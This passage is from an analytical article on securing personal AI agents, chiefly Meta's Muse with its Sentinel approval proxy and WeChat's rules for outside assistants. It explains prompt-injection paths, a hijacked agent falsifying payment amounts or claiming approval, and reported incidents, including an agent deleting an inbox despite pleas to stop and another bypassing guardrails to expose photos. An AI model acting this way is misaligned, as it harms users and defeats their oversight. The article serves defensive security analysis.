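2. The request reaches Sentinel on its way out of the machine.
3. Sentinel looks for a policy that covers the request. It can allow the request, block it or refer it to Ana.
4. If Sentinel refers it, Ana gets a notification and accepts or rejects the action.
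5. Once the request has approval, Sentinel replaces the stand-in with the real token and sends it on.

The last step comes from *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026). If a stranger's text led the agent to reveal everything it held, the stranger would get only the stand-in.

Stand-ins prevent theft of the token but not its misuse. If a policy lets Muse send email without asking, a stranger's text could lead the model to write a harmful email, and Sentinel would attach Ana's real token to it. The agent would then be a confused deputy, even though it never saw the token.

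Muse pays in a similar way, using Link, a Stripe payment service that creates a single-use card number so that neither the agent nor the shop sees the user's real card. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected the app's code, found three ways to check out, each with an "Allow or Deny" request first. Two exchange structured data with Shopify or Stripe. The third operates a web browser and types card details into whatever form the shop provides. Structured data is easy to check because it has separate fields for the shop and the amount. A form on an unfamiliar site has to be interpreted before it can be checked, and that interpretation could be wrong.

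### Why the model does not carry the question

Asking for Ana's approval in the chat is unreliable if the agent that asks her has come under a stranger's influence. O'Reilly, a researcher quoted in Krebs on Security (2026), studied exposed servers running OpenClaw, the open-source agent on which Meta modeled Muse. He pointed out that someone who controls an agent can also filter and change what its user sees.

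Sentinel asks the user for approval directly instead of relaying the question through Muse's model. If the model relayed it, text that got the model to propose a payment of $8,420 could also get it to describe the payment as $84.20, or to report that Ana had said yes when nobody had asked her. Meta also made the approval card, with its accept and reject buttons, a fixed part of the interface, so its form doesn't depend on what the model writes.

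This protects Ana only if the card shows the values Sentinel is about to send, rather than the model's summary of the action, which a stranger could influence. Even an accurate card wouldn't show which message the payee and amount came from unless the software tracked the origin of each value, as CaMeL does.

### How narrow a grant can be

Muse's permissions can be fairly narrow. A user can let Muse read email but not send it. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, a permission can also be limited to a single task, service or transaction, or to a set period. Ana could therefore grant something close to `payBill`, but she would have to choose it over broader options that would save her trouble next month.

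To avoid approval fatigue, Muse asks the user about sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, but goes ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorized. By default, it also does ordinary browsing without asking. This is sensible for usability, but data could leak through the browser. Microsoft engineers wrote of an agent they had built that every outbound channel can leak sensitive data, and a browser is an outbound channel.

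Under Meta's own Agents Rule of Two, Muse needs supervision because it reads text from strangers, has access to private data and acts on the outside world. Ana provides that supervision when she approves a purchase. If a standing permission covers the action, it goes ahead without her review, and safety depends on whether the policy was narrow enough.

### What people found before launch and after

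Meta delayed Muse's planned April release to improve security. Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, said the extra work had let Muse meet "the minimum bar". Employees testing it in the week of the launch still reported problems, according to a Reuters story carried by TechCentral. When one asked the agent to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, it got around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos. The published account doesn't establish which guardrail failed, so it's hard to tell whether the agent exceeded its authority or had more authority than anyone intended.

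A second set of problems concerned how the agent was isolated. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026), which draws on internal posts and an anonymous source at Meta, reports that engineers found flaws that could let a program break out of its virtual machine. At least one might have allowed an ordinary Muse user to read sensitive internal Meta databases. The repair work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before launch, and took a "handful of weeks and weekends". The fixes included reducing the number of network destinations that Muse's machines could reach.

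Meta fixed those particular flaws before launch, and such a rush isn't unusual for a large product. The source was still worried about "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and claimed that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. This is one person's account of colleagues' opinions, but the concern is sound because every user's privacy depends on the same virtualization software.

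Researchers have found more flaws since the launch:

- On 21 September, Patrick Wardle disclosed one in the Mac app, which Meta had released four days earlier. Malicious software already on the Mac could obtain the token that controls the user's Muse, because the app didn't make sure that it was sending the token to Meta. In a demonstration, Wardle used a hijacked session to get the location of a linked iPhone. Meta repaired the app within a day.
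- Later that week, The Information reported that an outside researcher had found a flaw that could open a user's virtual machine to an attacker. According to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse.
- In November, researchers found a chain of flaws through which a single malicious web page could expose a user's private chats, as Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reported.

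Wardle's attack did not involve Sentinel, which separates the agent from the user. A thief with the user's token acts as the user. The thief can give Muse instructions as if they were Ana's, and may also be able to answer its approval requests.

None of these reports shows that anyone used the flaws to harm a user. Several of the flaws came to light because Meta invites people to look for them. It pays up to $300,000 for an escape from the virtual machine and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. The second reward suggests that Meta doesn't expect Sentinel to stop every injection.

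The bounty doesn't address employers' difficulty in monitoring Muse. Muse gives each user a record of what it has done, but Columbus found no equivalent for a company's security team. Employees can connect Muse to a work service by giving it an API key, a string that a service issues to a program. This creates no OAuth approval, so a company that monitors only those approvals won't notice the connection.

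### Two ways for an outside assistant to use WeChat

Meta controls both Muse and Sentinel. WeChat has had to decide what other companies' agents may do inside its app, and has dealt with two very different designs.

The first arrived on 1 December 2025 with ZTE's Nubia M153 phone, which included ByteDance's assistant, Doubao. According to *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025), the phone gave Doubao a permission normally reserved for the manufacturer's own components. This let Doubao read the screen and simulate touches, so it could switch between apps, place orders and answer messages on spoken instructions.

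Users soon reported that when they tried this, WeChat logged them out and showed an error message about an abnormal login environment. Two large banks, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank, told people through their apps to turn the assistant off. WeChat denied taking any deliberate action and suggested that its ordinary security controls had caused the logouts. ByteDance said that Doubao used the permission only with the user's explicit consent, did not make payments or verify identities, and did not store screen content in the cloud. It then disabled the assistant's control of WeChat.

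ByteDance's assurances were about how Doubao would behave. A program that can press any button on the phone has, in Miller's terms, a topology-based bound that includes every signed-in app, including the bank's. The narrower bound holds only if Doubao reliably avoids pressing certain buttons, and a stranger's text on the screen might influence which buttons it presses. The user's consent doesn't reduce that risk.

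In June 2026, WeChat introduced an alternative, an agent-to-agent protocol that lets a phone maker's assistant and WeChat recognize each other and exchange requests (Caixin Global, *Tencent Opens WeChat to Handset Makers' AI Assistants*, 2026). Honor was the first to support it. Owners of recent Honor phones can ask the phone's assistant, YOYO, to start a WeChat call or send a message. Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo were to follow.

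Here, the user has to ask for the call, and WeChat has to accept that type of request from that assistant. A Chinese standards committee had called for something similar on the day Doubao's phone went on sale. Under its guidelines, agents must not get around an app's checks by imitating the user, though the committee acknowledges that a robust system of dual authorization will take time to build.

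YOYO doesn't need to see the screen to do this, so a stranger's message in an open chat has no obvious way to influence it. But YOYO can still send messages in Ana's name, and if something misled it, her sister could get a request for money from Ana's real account. WeChat's consent covers the type of request and the assistant that makes it, but doesn't establish that Ana chose the words.

### The designs side by side

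Microsoft 365 Copilot can search whatever the employee can open, so its reach depends on years of decisions about who may see which file.

| | Muse | WeChat's protocol, as YOYO uses it | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where credentials sit | On the user's virtual machine, outside the agent's cell | In the user's signed-in WeChat app | With the employee's work account |
| How far a grant reaches | As little as one transaction, or a whole service | Calls and messages | Email, files and chats the employee can open |
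| When it ends | After the task or period, or when the user withdraws it | Each command is separate | When the employee loses access |
| Who approves | A standing policy or the user | The user and WeChat | Whoever gave the employee access |
| What outsiders can examine | A published design account, the app's code and anything the bug bounty covers | Phone makers build their side of it | The running service, which researchers can test |

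The last column is the furthest from least authority. A colleague who shared a folder in 2019 did not anticipate an assistant that would search it in seconds and might be reading a stranger's email at the same time.

Microsoft puts much stricter limits on an agent that helps run systems on Azure, its cloud. Its engineers described the design in August 2026. Their first version kept the control software, the model's code, the tools and the credentials together on one machine. They concluded that an agent will eventually do whatever its environment permits, and moved policy enforcement out of its reach. The agent now gets authority for each task and loses it when the task ends. This is easier to arrange for an engineer's repair job, which has a clear beginning and end, than for an office assistant that might get a question about anything.

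The same choice applies to OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, as to Muse. Fortune reported in December 2026, in "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...", that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. A Dot with an email account and a means of payment would have all three properties in Meta's rule. OpenAI's advice to business customers about untrusted content also applies to Dots.

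### Muse's limits against known incidents

Meta's published design can be compared with the incidents described earlier and with another in Gizmodo's *Meta Is Building an Encrypted Chatbot After AI Agents Went Rogue*. Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave OpenClaw access to her inbox, and it deleted her email while she pleaded with it to stop. The article also reports that the March data exposure inside Meta, which lasted about two hours, happened because an employee followed an agent's bad advice.

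The verdicts below come from analysis, not tests. They assume that Sentinel works as Meta describes and that an agent with Muse's limits had been in the same position.

| Incident | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw deletes an inbox | Would be stopped | Read-only access rules out deletion, and with broader access Sentinel should ask before something so hard to undo |
| Copilot leaks internal files | Would be limited | Sentinel checks what leaves, but data could still go to a destination that a policy allows |
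| Gemini opens windows | Would be limited | Sentinel could ask the user, unless a standing permission covers the windows |
| Comet gives away a login code | Would be limited | The agent could still read the code in the inbox, but posting it should need approval |
| Grok Bot reveals bank balances | Would be limited | Different users' agents have separate machines, but one user's agents share a machine |
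| Agentforce sends out customer records | Would not be stopped | The destination was on the approved list |
| Grok's reply triggers a Bankr payment | Would not be stopped | Grok was allowed to post replies, and another company's bot turned one into a payment |
| Instagram takeovers | Would not be stopped | The faulty check was in Meta's account recovery system, outside any user's machine |
| Bad advice exposes data at Meta | Would not be stopped | An employee made the change |
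| AI tool in the Binance theft | Cannot be told from public documents | Nobody has published what access the tool had or who directed it |

Muse gets only one clear success, but the table isn't a fair score because Meta designed Sentinel to protect one person's accounts from that person's agent, and several of these failures happened elsewhere. The four limited cases are more informative. In each, an outsider or an accident could do less harm, and how much less would depend on what the user had already authorized. Muse is much safer with every permission set to "ask first" than after six months of standing approvals.

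WeChat's protocol would do better in some of these cases, because an assistant that can only place calls and send messages can't read a login code or copy a bank balance, though it also can't pay Ana's electricity bill.

### A referee who owns a team

A platform that limits its own agent also gains from what the agent does. Meta writes Muse's default policies, runs Sentinel on its own servers and sells subscriptions to heavy users at $20 and $100 a month. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that the company was also exploring ways to earn money from commerce. Every approval request gives the user a chance to abandon a purchase, so a company paid for purchases would have a reason to ask less often.

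Meta also has a financial incentive to use Muse's data for advertising. It took in $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and Muse will receive information about what people intend to buy. Meta promises not to share users' conversations or the data in their virtual machines with its advertising systems. For now, users have to trust that promise. David Singleton, a Meta vice president, acknowledged to Wired that the company could technically look inside the machines, although its policies forbid it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026).

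Meta planned to replace the promise with encryption before the end of 2026. Only the user would hold the key to its Confidential VM. This would limit Meta, but it wouldn't change any verdict in the table, because injected text would still reach the model inside the machine. Meta would also find it harder to notice fraud that targets many users at once.

Meta also has strong reasons to be careful. A breach of people's inboxes could end the product, and the company delayed the launch for months. Those reasons probably do more to prevent visible disasters than to prevent a default that leads people to spend slightly more each month than they would have chosen to.

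The rules a platform sets for other companies' agents raise a different problem, because a sound security rule can also keep out a competitor. The Doubao dispute can be read as an attempt to protect security or to block a rival.

Tencent's security argument is strong. An app can't easily tell simulated touches for a willing user from those made by a thief's software, so an app that allows the first also lets in the second. The banks reacted as WeChat did, even though they had no assistant of their own to protect from Doubao. If a payment went wrong, the customer would probably complain to the bank or to WeChat first. Pony Ma, Tencent's chairman, has called assistants that record the screen "extremely unsafe and irresponsible", and research on screen-operating agents gives his view considerable support.

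But ByteDance is one of Tencent's main rivals, and Tencent began testing Xiaowei about six months after Doubao lost access. Xiaowei itself often read the screen in early tests. Tencent can fairly reply that Xiaowei did this inside one app, while Doubao could reach the whole phone. Still, the rule left WeChat's own agent as the only one that could order a coffee through a mini-program, while Honor's assistant got access to calls and messages. Zhou Jingping, chief security officer of the Chinese firm Knownsec, saw the dispute as fundamentally a fight over who controls access to users' data. That could be true even if no one at WeChat singled out Doubao, because an automatic control that logs out every outside assistant protects Tencent's position just as well.

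Shops are having the same argument. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped for its users, and Perplexity called Amazon a bully. The restaurant booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Brent W Peterson, who writes about agents in commerce, thinks an agent that types card details into a form looks like the spam bots that shops have fought for years. Shops could solve part of this by accepting agents that identify themselves, but requiring an agreement for access favors large companies. Shopify's route for agents requires approval from both Shopify and each merchant, and Manil Uppal, who builds tools for shopping agents, argues that in practice only the biggest platforms can use it.

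A refusal is easier to accept as a security measure if the platform limits its own agent in the same way and offers the same narrow functions to any rival that meets published conditions. Someone outside the platform should also be able to review its refusals. Tencent already has a protocol that lets an outside assistant place a call without seeing the screen. If that protocol makes YOYO safe enough, Tencent would need a specific reason to refuse Doubao the same two functions.
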